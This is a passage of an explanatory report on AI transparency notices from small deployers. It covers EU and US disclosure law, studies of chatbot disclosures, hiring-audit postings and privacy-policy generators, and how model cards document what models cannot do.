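# Do small deployers' AI transparency notices inform anyone?

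## What is an AI transparency notice, and what must a small business disclose?

An AI transparency notice is a text, label or message that an organisation uses to tell people about its use of artificial intelligence. Examples include the line "You are chatting with an AI" above a chat window, a paragraph about AI in a hospital's patient leaflet, and a caption under a synthetic photograph. Laws in the European Union and several American states now require some of these notices, and the requirements depend on whether an organisation is a provider or a deployer. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its own work. Most small businesses that use AI are deployers, because they buy their AI systems.

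Suppose a dental clinic has nine staff, none of them an AI specialist. It pays a software company a monthly fee for a chatbot that answers questions on its website about bookings, prices and insurance. The chatbot handles opening hours and the price of a cleaning well, but it is less reliable on insurance. It occasionally confuses two plans and tells a patient that hers covers a crown when it does not, and she finds out when the bill comes.

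The clinic could post an AI-identity notice, such as "You are chatting with an AI." The patient then knows what is answering her, but not how well it answers. The clinic could instead post an error warning, such as "AI can make mistakes. Please check important information." The same warning appears under every reply, whether about opening hours or a crown, so it doesn't help her tell good answers from bad ones. A third option is a limitation statement, such as "This chatbot often gets insurance cover wrong. Please phone reception before you rely on it." Anyone can copy an identity notice or an error warning from another website, but to write the limitation statement, somebody has to have tested this chatbot on insurance questions and counted its mistakes.

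### Five steps from a notice to a better outcome

A notice fully informs the patient only if she sees it, reads it, understands it, decides differently because of it, and ends up better off for the decision. Each step depends on the one before, so the losses multiply. If half of the clinic's patients who reached each step got through it, about 3% (1 in 32) would end up better off. The one-half figure is invented, and people do sometimes skip a step (a robot icon may register with someone who reads nothing), but the arithmetic shows how a notice can work fairly well at every step and still help hardly anyone.

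A notice can change a reader's decision without leaving them better off. A patient who reads that AI can make mistakes may stop trusting the chatbot altogether. She might then phone reception to check opening hours that the chatbot had given correctly, or ignore a correct answer about her insurance and pay for a filling herself. Researchers use the term over-reliance for following an AI's advice when it is wrong. A notice that reduces over-reliance by making people reject good advice too replaces one error with another. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

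Most studies measure one or two of the steps. A website's logs record whether a banner appeared and whether someone clicked on it. A quiz measures comprehension by asking readers questions about the notice. A laboratory task with a planted wrong answer measures readers' decisions. Measuring the outcome would require following the patients' bills, which is slower and more expensive. A good result at one step doesn't guarantee a good result at the others, since nine in ten readers may understand a notice that few people ever open.

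### Who owes what under Article 50

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024, and Article 50, its article on transparency, has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which appeared on 20 July, less than two weeks before the deadline, are the starting point for understanding what the article requires in practice. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively, but they will shape what supervisors expect, as the law firm William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026) points out.

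Under Article 50, providers must design any AI system that interacts directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI. Providers must also put machine-readable marks on synthetic images, audio, video and text. Deployers must inform the people they expose to emotion recognition (software that infers feelings from data such as a face or voice) or biometric categorisation (software that sorts people into groups by bodily data). Deployers must also disclose deepfakes and any AI-generated text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest.

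The software company must ensure that the dental chatbot identifies itself for as long as the product is in use, whoever installs it. The clinic, as a deployer, owes its patients no notice about the chatbot under this article. The article also requires no notice when the receptionist drafts her emails with an AI tool, then checks and sends them herself, because the patient is corresponding with a person.

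The clinic itself would have to tell callers if it bought telephone software that inferred anxiety from their voices. If it advertised whitening with an AI-made picture of the results, it might have to label the picture. Addleshaw Goddard (2026), another law firm, summarises the guidelines as treating an advertisement as a deepfake when its AI-generated image could mislead people about the real product's appearance. An AI-written article on fluoride in the town's water would probably need a label too, unless someone had reviewed it and taken editorial responsibility. The review must cover the substance and include fact-checking, and William Fry adds that a superficial or automated check will not qualify. A deployer cannot rely on the provider's invisible marks, because people must be able to perceive the label without any tool.

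A small firm can become a provider without meaning to. An organisation that builds a chatbot in-house, or has one built, and runs it under its own name is a provider. So is a company that modifies someone else's generative system, for instance with new training data, and puts it into service under its own name. If the clinic has someone connect a language model to its website and launches the result as its own "Molly", it becomes a provider and is itself responsible for the identity notice. If it only types a price list into the settings of a bought product, it probably remains a user, since the European Commission regards a business that fits a finished product into its existing processes without modifying it as that product's user. It is less clear whether replacing the vendor's logo with the clinic's would make the clinic a provider, because the example in the guidelines involves both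 a new name and a modification.

### What the notice has to look like

Whoever must give the notice may choose its form, but the information must be clear and distinguishable, and people must receive it no later than the first interaction. The European Commission takes "clear" to mean that people, including those with disabilities, will notice the information, understand it easily and have access to it, and "distinguishable" to mean that it stands apart from its surroundings. For a chatbot, this means a notice at the start of each session and an honest answer whenever users ask what they are talking to.

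The guidelines also list disclosures that are not enough by themselves, such as a clause in the terms and conditions. The word "assistant" is too vague, and "Services on this website use AI" is too general because it does not tell visitors which part of the site is the AI. "This system uses LLMs" (large language models, the software behind most chatbots) names a technology without explaining what that means for the visitor.

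One prominent notice before the first exchange will satisfy the duty in most cases. In riskier settings, such as insurance, health advice and complaints handling, the European Commission also expects periodic reminders. A chatbot that tells patients what their plan covers comes close to that list. But the Commission also tells providers in its guidelines to keep notices proportionate, because people stop noticing a message that is always there, which designers call "banner blindness". Providers therefore have to judge how often to repeat the notice.

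No notice is needed if a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person would find it obvious that they are dealing with AI. This standard comes from European consumer law. To apply it, a provider first works out who is likely to encounter the system, including people other than its intended customers, and then asks what an average member of that audience would realise. The European Commission wants the exception read narrowly, with "almost no doubt left" about what the person is dealing with. Knowing that chatbots exist doesn't mean a person will recognise one. A coding tool open only to professional developers qualifies for the exception, as does an internal assistant for trained staff, but a help-desk chatbot on a public platform does not. A dental practice would have a weak case for claiming it because its patients include children and the elderly.

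Fines for breaching Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, which the EU generally defines as firms with fewer than 250 staff and limited turnover, the maximum is whichever is *lower*. The maximum is therefore €60 million for a company with a turnover of €2 billion and €36,000 for a clinic with a turnover of €1.2 million, which can be fined only for breaching its own duties. Authorities must also consider a small firm's economic viability when setting the fine.

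The chatbot rule is meant to do more than identify the AI. Drawing on the act's recitals, the European Commission explains that people should be able to make informed decisions about a system's outputs, avoid over-reliance and calibrate their trust, which are the fourth and fifth steps. But the provider only has to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. The patient must rely on her own belief about how often such software is wrong about crowns, and that belief may be too pessimistic or too optimistic. The rule works as intended only if people already have roughly accurate views of what AI gets wrong, which the article does not ensure.

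### Colorado, and some other states

American rules on AI notices come mainly from the states. The *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, lists about 126 bills on chatbots alone, across 37 states, in one year. Colorado matters most for small deployers because it passed a broad AI law in 2024 and later reconsidered it.

That 2024 law, Senate Bill 24-205, was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. It never did, because on 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189, which repeals and replaces it. According to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026), the new law drops the duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, the risk-management programmes, the yearly impact assessments and the duty to report discrimination to the state's attorney general.

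The 2024 act made an exception for small deployers. A business with fewer than 50 full-time-equivalent employees could skip the risk programme, the impact assessment and a public statement about its systems if it did not train the system on its own data and met a few other conditions. It still had to notify consumers. Nobody has to write a risk programme or an impact assessment under the new act, so the exception has lost most of its purpose. *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the Colorado General Assembly's official summary of the new act, mentions exemptions for entities that comply with certain other laws but gives no headcount threshold. Small firms must still give notice.

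The new act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers software that materially influences a "consequential decision", one about a person's access to things like jobs, housing, credit, insurance or health care. A deployer must give consumers clear and conspicuous notice where they encounter such software. If the decision goes against a consumer, the deployer must send them a plain-language account of the software's role within 30 days, and the consumer may ask for corrections to their data and for a human to review the decision. A furniture shop that uses software to score customers for instalment plans would probably be covered, since the state's draft rules count instalment plans as a financial service.

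If the dental clinic were in Denver, most of the act's requirements would not apply to it. The law firm Snell & Wilmer (2026) notes that the act excludes customer-service triage and administrative routing, which is most of what the chatbot does. HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, also normally covers practices that bill insurers electronically. If it covers the clinic, Ropes & Gray explains, the clinic owes patients a general notice about its use of advanced technologies in place of many of the act's other duties. The clinic may include that notice in its existing notice of patients' rights.

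The detailed rules are still unsettled. The Colorado Department of Law's first draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), dates from August. It would require plain language without technical or legal jargon, in the languages the business ordinarily uses with its customers, and in a format that people can read on a phone. A revised draft followed on 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complains on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that deployers would have to name every source of the personal data behind a decision, including data brokers, and that the state offers no grace period. The state has said only that enforcement will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". The trade group NetChoice objects that accumulating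 notices "train consumers to ignore notices altogether". Industry has an interest in fewer notices, but the European Commission has the same worry about banner blindness. A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could still delay the act, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May, although Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave 1 January as the deadline in late November.

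Colorado's other new law, House Bill 26-1263, covers chatbots directly, and its duties also begin on 1 January 2027. Operators must disclose that the service is AI, follow a protocol when users mention suicide or self-harm, and take extra precautions with minors. They may not present the chatbot's output as the work of a licensed health, legal or similar professional. The House's amended text from April, *House Bill 26-1263* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), required the disclosure at the start of each day's first conversation, and then either permanently on screen or at least every three hours.

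That rule very likely does not apply to the clinic. The April text excluded programs designed mainly for customer service and programs used by HIPAA-covered businesses. A Senate committee amendment (2026) added an exclusion for chatbots that are a feature of another website and do not simulate companionship. The law firm Seyfarth describes the resulting act as aimed at general-purpose consumer services.

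Rules elsewhere vary, and of the three described here, only Maine's clearly applies to a chatbot on a dentist's website. Maine's 2025 law bars businesses from using a chatbot in a way that could make a reasonable consumer think it is human, unless they tell the consumer otherwise. Connecticut's Senate Bill 5, as the *AI Regulatory Roundup* (2026) described it in May, would require companion chatbots to identify themselves at the start of each interaction. California has added duties for companion chatbots open to children, including risk assessments and a published child-safety policy, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado*.

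### What the contracts add

Contracts between businesses can also require them to make disclosures to customers. William Fry advises firms in the EU to write terms that guarantee the upstream provider's marks are present and restrict the removal of marks and labels. A clinic that bought its chatbot on such terms would breach them if it hid the label.

The companies that develop the underlying models set conditions too. Anthropic's usage policy for its Claude models, in force from September 2025, required businesses with customer-facing chatbots to tell users that they were interacting with an AI. For consumer-facing uses in sensitive fields, such as medical guidance and insurance coverage decisions, it also called for a qualified professional to review the output and for the business to disclose AI's part in the advice. Such terms apply wherever the customer is. A software company that built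 the dental chatbot on Claude would have had to make sure users in Denver were told it was an AI, though state law there probably doesn't require this.

### Identity is common, limits are rare

The table sets these rules against the two things a patient might most want to know.

| Rule | Who must act | Must people learn that AI is involved? | Must they learn where it fails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50, chatbots | Provider | Yes, unless obvious | No |
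| EU AI Act, Article 50, deepfakes, public-interest text, emotion recognition, biometric categorisation | Deployer | Yes | No |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Deployer | Yes, for consequential decisions | No, but the developer must tell the deployer |
| Colorado HB 26-1263 | Operator of a general-purpose chatbot | Yes | No |
| Maine's 2025 law | Business using the chatbot | Yes, if people could be misled | No |
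| Anthropic's 2025 usage policy | Business customer | Yes | No |

None of these rules requires the general error warning either. A business that writes "AI can make mistakes" under its chat window usually does so by choice or because the vendor's software included the sentence.

Colorado's SB 26-189 requires developers to give deployers documentation of a system's known limitations. The Colorado Department of Law would require that documentation to convey "a meaningful understanding and accurate expectations". A company that builds a product on somebody else's model would have to collect the model developer's documentation and pass it on to its own customers. The deployer must tell the consumer that it uses the software and what part the software played in a decision, but it need not disclose the known limitations. The documentation duty also covers only software used in consequential decisions,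 so the vendor of a booking chatbot need not document its limitations. In Europe at least, the clinic's patient can count on learning that an AI told her the crown was covered. Whether anyone tells her that the AI often confuses insurance plans depends on whether the vendor checked for the problem and the clinic asked about it.

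## What do small deployers publish?

In *Examining Transparency Requirements for AI-Based Chatbots and Websites*, Vesala, Rauti and colleagues (2026) at the University of Turku looked at what Finland's wellbeing services counties disclose about the chatbots on their websites. These 21 regional public bodies provide health and social care, and 12 of them had working chatbots. The researchers knew of no earlier study of AI chatbots under Article 50. Their paper came out in April 2026, so it describes the websites as they were before the article applied.

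### Twelve Finnish chatbots

The researchers tested each chatbot with the same script, first in English and then in Finnish. They described a common cold and then chest pain, each time asking for advice and whether they could ignore the symptom. They recorded whether the chatbot seemed to run on generative AI or on fixed rules, whether it disclosed the AI before the conversation began, whether it asked for the user's approval, and which company had developed it. They also read the counties' privacy policies.

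Only one chatbot identified itself as AI. Its greeting began "Hi, I'm an AI-powered", followed by the bot's name, and the researchers recorded this as a "maybe" because the line might not be clear enough for Article 50. Another chat window warned of errors and said not to use the bot for treatment recommendations, but it did not mention AI. No chatbot asked for approval. None of the privacy policies mentioned the chatbots or AI, so patients could not learn from them what happened to the symptoms they typed in.

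Only one of the twelve chatbots identified itself as AI, but some of the others may not have needed to. Two clearly used generative AI, and one of those identified itself. The other ten behaved like rule-based programs, with set menus and replies to keywords. A program that only follows rules written by people is not an AI system under the act and needs no notice. But these ten are hard to classify from outside, and three of them run on Telia Ace, whose marketing promises AI features that the researchers could not see at work. The share of chatbots needing a notice that identified themselves is therefore somewhere between one in two and one in twelve. Patients are no better placed to judge, since even the researchers sometimes found it hard to tell whether they were chatting with a program or a person.

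In a first test with the script, the researchers also found that one of the two generative chatbots recognised the cold only in Finnish and the chest pain only in English. This would have belonged in a limitation statement, since a Finnish speaker with chest pain would want to know it. Vesala and colleagues report no notice that mentioned it, although a few scripted questions were enough to find it.

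Twelve websites are too few to give a rate for other deployers, and a county that runs health care for a whole region presumably has lawyers and data-protection staff that a nine-person dental clinic lacks. The way the counties got their chatbots is still relevant to small firms. Three of the chatbots came from Telia Ace, two from VideoVisit and one from boost.ai, and none of these six identified itself as AI. The researchers could not identify the developers of the other six. A clinic that buys a chatbot off the shelf also starts with whatever greeting the vendor wrote. The researchers could not tell whether a county had customised its chatbot enough to become the provider, and they suspect that the counties may struggle to tell too.

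### Hiring software in New York City

New York City has a longer record of notices, because its Local Law 144 has required them since July 2023. The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. An independent auditor must test the software every year for bias by sex and race. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates. Most employers rent the software. A dental clinic in Manhattan that let a rented program rank applicants for a hygienist's job would have to meet all these requirements, even though it could not see how the program works.

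For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students looked for these documents in autumn 2023 as a job seeker would. They spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. Across 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports (5%) and 13 notices (3%). Among the 267 employers with jobs open in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The sample leaned towards employers that recruit Cornell graduates and offer well-known internships, so it provides little evidence about small businesses such as corner shops. It also included employers that the researchers already knew had published an audit, which may have pushed the rates up.

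The documents the students found were often confusing. Some employers put them in a website footer, others in a careers FAQ or a downloadable PDF. Several apparent notices actually stated that the company did not use such tools. One employer posted an audit under a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not apply to its software. Only three notices listed the types of data that the software used. There were 13 different audit reports among the 18 posted, because some employers had posted the same report as their software vendor.

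A longer search found more, but not many more. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for hundreds of hours over more than a year, and by November 2024 they had 44 reports covering 116 bias audits. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. According to an industry report they cite, more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, which often includes AI. The city keeps no public register of audits, and some older reports disappeared when employers or auditors posted the next year's at the same web address.

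### What a missing notice can mean

Wright and colleagues argue that these numbers cannot show that nearly everyone ignores the law, because an employer with no audit or notice on its website may or may not be breaking it. They coined the term "null compliance" for this problem. The employer may not use hiring software, or may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that the law does not cover the software it uses. It may never have heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It may have an audit and be keeping it private to avoid trouble. It may notify candidates by email or post, which the law allows and which the students could not see because they did not apply for the jobs. The documents may also be online somewhere the students did not look.

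The law's definition makes this worse, because coverage depends on how an employer uses the software. The law applies to an employer that gives a program's score more weight than any other factor, but not to one that uses the same program and treats the score as one factor among several. Outsiders cannot see how much weight an employer gives the score. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

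Nobody can calculate a compliance rate from a count of notices without knowing how many employers the law covers. If one in ten of the 267 employers with open jobs used covered software, the 14 audits would mean that about half of the covered employers had complied. If one in two used it, only about one in ten would have complied. Wright and colleagues know of no reliable figure for how many employers use such software.

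Some employers may also publish no notice because they don't use AI hiring tools. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes New York employers who avoided the tools because of the law, even though the city was not enforcing it. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used hiring software elsewhere but not for jobs in the city.

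Others have a reason not to publish. The audits report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If 50 of 100 men advance and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8, and American regulators generally treat anything lower as a sign of possible discrimination. Of the 386 ratios in the published audits, only nine fell below 0.8. Perhaps the software was mostly fair, or perhaps employers withheld bad results. Wright and colleagues note that auditors interviewed for a companion study had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a bad result without breaking that law, but doing so gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue. A clinic that posted its chatbot's error rate on insurance questions would face a milder version of the same problem.

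The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, note that these companies came from lists of employers that had already published an audit, so the comparison doesn't cover employers that published nothing.

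The department mostly waited for complaints about those employers and received few. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 hotline, 75% of their calls about hiring software never reached the department. On one call, the hotline told the caller to complain to the employer. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but a low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance when most calls are misdirected. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full, but declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained staff and a research division, and has proposed rules on AI chatbots.

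### How small organisations write their notices

The Finnish and New York studies all predate August 2026, and none was designed to sample small firms. Privacy policies show more directly how small organisations write legal texts. Many use a policy generator, an online tool that asks the owner questions and assembles a policy from stock clauses. The popular generators in Switzerland are free or cost up to about $100 a year. One of them, PrivacyBee, advertises that it scans the website and writes the policy without the owner filling in a form.

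In *Overcoming Language Barriers*, Nenadic, Rodriguez and Calandrino (2026) collected privacy policies from about 35,000 Swiss and EU websites a week before Switzerland revised its privacy law in September 2023 and again a month after. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 to check each policy for seven items, such as who controls the data and whether users may have it erased, after testing the model against 120 hand-annotated policies. EU privacy law requires all seven items, one of them only where it applies, while Swiss law requires only the controller, the purposes and any automated decisions.

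Less visited sites used policy generators more often. In October 2023, 4.2% of policies on the most visited sites (the top 5,000 in any country) named the generator that produced them, compared with 13.8% for sites in the 10,000 to 50,000 bands and 16.2% for less visited sites. Among sites aimed only at Switzerland, the share was 18.2%. These are minimum figures, because some generated policies may not name their generator. Generated policies were more complete on every item but one.

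| Item in the policy | No generator | Generator |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the data | 78.8% | 88.3% |
| Purposes of using the data | 98.6% | 100.0% |
| Right to see and correct data | 79.7% | 83.8% |
| Right to erasure | 81.8% | 84.0% |
| Right to move data elsewhere | 56.0% | 69.0% |
| Right to complain to a regulator | 53.7% | 68.7% |
| Automated decisions | 22.6% | 15.1% |
| Average | 67.3% | 72.7% |
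| Number of policies | 12,313 | 2,020 |

Popular sites had more complete policies, averaging 74.9% for the top 5,000 against 67.5% for the rest. Policies made with a generator were about as complete as those of the most visited sites, and Nenadic and colleagues report that the pattern holds when they split the sites by popularity. The generator did not necessarily cause the difference, since an owner who looks for one may already be more careful than one who copies a competitor's policy.

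Completeness also varied widely between generators. Policies from DGD, a German tool, contained 98.1% of the items on average, and those from eRecht24, also German, contained 45.0%. Nenadic and colleagues found the same sentence about users' rights in 92.3% of the eRecht24 policies. The sentence omits the right to move data and the right to complain, so only 5.8% of these policies included either right. eRecht24's own checklist had listed both as mandatory since at least 2022, but the websites had kept the old sentence. SwissAnwalt, the most widely used generator, made users' rights an optional tick box, unticked by default, and about four in ten of its policies did not mention the right to erasure.

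### Can a template describe one particular chatbot?

The row on automated decisions bears most on AI notices. Every website has a data controller, but only some businesses use software to make decisions about people, and only their policies should mention it. Whether a policy did so depended heavily on the generator. Such decisions were mentioned in 99.2% of policies from DGD, 1.4% from SwissAnwalt and 0.6% from Datenschutzpartner, another Swiss tool. It is hard to believe that the businesses using these tools differ that much. GPT-5 was weakest on this item, and if it misclassified a stock sentence it would have misclassified every copy, so the exact percentages may be off. Even so, a reader of such a policy learns more about which tool the owner used than about how the business uses software.

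A template can still include some facts about a particular system. A clinic can name its chatbot in a questionnaire, and the generator can then insert the vendor's name and a link to its privacy terms. A scanner like PrivacyBee's might detect the chatbot automatically. If the generator also offered standard notices that the chatbot is an AI and can make mistakes, more clinics would probably post them, as privacy tools seem to have led more clinics to mention the right to complain.

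A limitation statement needs facts about the particular chatbot, which no stock clause contains. The dental clinic's chatbot confuses two insurance plans because of the plans the clinic accepts, the documents someone loaded into the chatbot and the model it ran on that month. A generator could include an empty box for known problems, but filling it in would take an afternoon of test questions, and many SwissAnwalt users left out a paragraph they could have added with one click. The text would also go out of date whenever the vendor changed the model, and an outdated clause can stay online for a long time, as the eRecht24 sentence did. The clinic could fill in the box with less work if its vendor or the model's developer had already done the testing and published the results in a form the clinic could use.

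## Can a small deployer learn its system's limits from a model card?

A model card is a short document in which the developer of an AI model reports the model's purpose, test results and weaknesses. The dental clinic could rely on a card instead of its own testing only if developers write the weaknesses down and those weaknesses also appear in the chatbot that someone else built on the model.

### What a card should contain

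In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), most of them at Google, proposed that developers release every trained model with a record of one or two pages. Other researchers had just found systematic errors in software that was already on sale. After commercial face-recognition systems failed to detect her face, Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, showed that such systems made disproportionately many errors on groups such as darker-skinned women. Buyers could not have known this in advance because they received little or no information about performance.

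The proposed card has nine sections. Developers state who made the model, when, and which version it is, then describe its intended uses. They name the factors that might affect its performance, such as the camera used or the age or skin type of the people photographed. They explain their metrics, evaluation data and training data, give the results, and finish with ethical considerations and a section of caveats and recommendations.

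Mitchell and colleagues wanted separate results for each group because an average can hide a serious fault. Suppose a developer tests a face detector on 1,000 photographs, 800 of people from one group and 200 of people from another, and it misses 8 faces in the larger group and 42 in the smaller. The overall error rate is 5%, but the rate is 1% for the larger group and 21% for the smaller. If the developer reports only the 5%, the figure is accurate but of no use to people in the smaller group.

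Developers should also list uses that are out of scope. This idea came from warning labels on food and toys, and one example in the proposal is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or part of a word). That is a limitation statement because it tells a reader which texts not to use with the model.

Mitchell and colleagues list organisations deciding whether to adopt a system among the readers of a model card, along with people affected by the system, who might use the card to seek a remedy. The dental clinic and its patient are therefore both intended readers. But the two sample cards in the proposal describe a smile detector and a toxic comment detector. Each does one narrow job, so its developer can list the conditions under which it fails. This is much harder for a general language model, which one customer uses to write code and another to answer questions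 about dental crowns.

### How many developers write down the limits

The largest count of model cards comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) found that 32,111 of the 74,970 models on the site on 1 October 2022 (43%) had cards. Those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers then searched each card for keywords to see which sections its developer had filled in.

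| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Most developers described how they had trained the model, and about one in six of those with a card described the model's limits. Including models without cards, about 7.5% of all models on the site had a limitations section.

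Many of these sections would not have helped a user much. When Liang and colleagues sorted their sentences by theme, 27% of the sections discussed limits of the model itself, such as its maximum input length, and 30% discussed gaps or biases in its training data. Disclaimers such as "not intended for production" appeared in 12% of the sections, but in 89% of those for the 100 most downloaded models. Such a disclaimer protects the developer but, like a general error warning, does not tell the user what this model is bad at.

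Developers may leave out the limitations section because it is hard to write. In Hugging Face's user study, limitations and uses were the two sections people found most difficult. Developers also gain little from listing faults that may send users to a rival model, and a card, unlike a scientific paper, has no reviewer who might ask for them. The share of cards with a limitations section was falling.

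Environmental impact sections, by contrast, were becoming more common, and software was writing most of them. About 85% (542 of 639) matched the standard text of two Hugging Face tools that build a model and part of its card together. Such a tool can record a model's carbon emissions during training, but like the Swiss privacy-policy generators, it cannot report faults that nobody has tested for.

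### The picture since 2025

The Hugging Face count predates ChatGPT, and a clinic today is more likely to depend on a model from one of a few large companies. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang's *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) compared the documents for five leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, and examined 100 varied Hugging Face cards. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and test metrics. Many mentioned limitations, but few went into detail. The researchers counted any mention and chose a small, varied sample, so these results do not mean that practice has improved since 2022.

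The cards were also hard to compare. Their developers used 947 different section names, and usage information alone appeared under 97 of them. A clinic owner comparing two cards would have to work out whether "Caveats" in one covers the same topics as "Risks" in the other.

Mamirov and colleagues also scored the public documentation of 50 models. Their software searched the web for each topic on a list, and three language models voted on whether the developer had covered the topic in detail, only mentioned it or left it out. Hallucination, the tendency of a model to state false things fluently, is the fault that would worry a dental patient most. Together, the 50 models earned only 76 of the 200 points available for documenting it. The exact figure is uncertain because the search may have missed some documents and the language models may have misjudged what they read.

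The Foundation Model Transparency Index has assessed the companies themselves since 2023. Its third and most recent edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 developers on 100 items, from the sources of their training data to their policies on misuse. The average was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The score fell partly because the researchers replaced many items and set stricter criteria for others, and partly because some companies had stopped disclosing things that they used to disclose. Companies had also become less willing to take part. According to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary from Stanford CRFM, which helped create the index, 30% of the companies contacted agreed to prepare a report, down from 74% a year earlier.

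The two assessments, both from December 2025, disagree about xAI, the developer of Grok. It scored about 80% in the *AI Transparency Atlas* and 14 out of 100 in the index, where it tied for last place. Mamirov and colleagues gave almost half of the Atlas's points to safety tests and catastrophic risks, which xAI documents at length. Wan and colleagues' index also covered data, computing power, energy, and who uses the model. A company can score well without disclosing everything, so the clinic cannot assume from a high score that its own question has been answered.

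Neither scheme gives separate credit for describing the ordinary tasks that a model gets wrong. Wan and colleagues merged the index's earlier group of items on limitations into the group on risks. Earlier editions also checked whether a layperson could understand the developer's account of the risks, but none of the 100 items in the 2025 edition checks this. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, yet a dentist could read everything IBM has published without learning how one of its models handles two similar insurance plans.

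### Do people choose models by their cards?

Liang and colleagues ran a rare direct test of whether a model card has any effect. They picked 42 popular models on Hugging Face that had no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card of roughly 600 words for each model, taking about 40 minutes per card. They published 26 of the cards in one week of November 2022 and 16 the next week, then compared the models' weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after. They also tracked downloads of 92 similar models whose cards they left alone.

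Downloads of the 16 models in the later batch rose by 29% (95% confidence interval about 11% to 48%), while downloads of the comparison models did not change significantly. In the larger batch of 26, downloads rose about as much with new cards (2.2%) as without them (2.4%).

Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving, when people download fewer models, may have masked an effect in the earlier batch. This is unconvincing because the three weeks after publication included the holiday, on 24 November 2022, for both batches. With only 16 models, a jump in the popularity of two or three could also account for much of the 29%. A good card may attract some extra users, but this experiment cannot settle the question, and the researchers call for larger randomised trials.

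Even if the 29% figure were firm, a download count would not show whether anyone opened the card, let alone read its limitations section. Someone who read that section and recognised a problem might well have chosen another model, which would lower the count. A card could raise downloads by informing users well or merely by making the model look professional.

These were also downloads by people who can install a model themselves. The dental clinic buys a finished chatbot and never visits Hugging Face. If anyone reads the card, it is a programmer at the software company, months before the clinic signs up. Much of the card is meant for programmers. The most common theme in the training sections was training settings, such as the number of passes over the data, which a receptionist could not use.

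### The model on the card and the chatbot on the website

When a patient types "Does my plan cover a crown?" into a typical chatbot of this kind, the vendor's software searches the documents the clinic has loaded and picks the passage that seems closest to the question. It sends the language model that passage, the question and a set of standing instructions (the prompt), and the model writes the reply.

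Each of these steps can produce the wrong answer. The search may pick the passage for the wrong plan, which the model then summarises accurately, giving the patient a fluent description of the wrong insurance. The document may be last year's. The prompt may tell the model to be helpful and never to tell people to phone. The patient may have written "my work insurance", which could mean either plan. Even a model whose card reports no problems would fail in all four cases, and testing the model alone would not reveal the fault.

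A system can also do better than its model card suggests. A card may report that a model knows little about dental insurance, but the clinic's documents may supply everything it needs. In *AA-Omniscience*, a paper on a test of factual knowledge, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, answered only 16% of their hard questions correctly but seldom guessed when it did not know. They thought such models might be particularly suitable for systems that look things up.

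Benchmark scores, the main evidence on most cards, can also mislead, because a model that was trained on the test questions may answer them partly from memory. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. The clinic's patients will ask about a price list that changed in March, and memory won't help the system there because those questions aren't in anyone's training data.

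The clinic may not know which model it has, and the software company may switch to a newer or cheaper one overnight without changing how the chat window looks. Mamirov and colleagues complain that developers rarely update a model's documentation after major changes.

### What a guessing rate of 59% means

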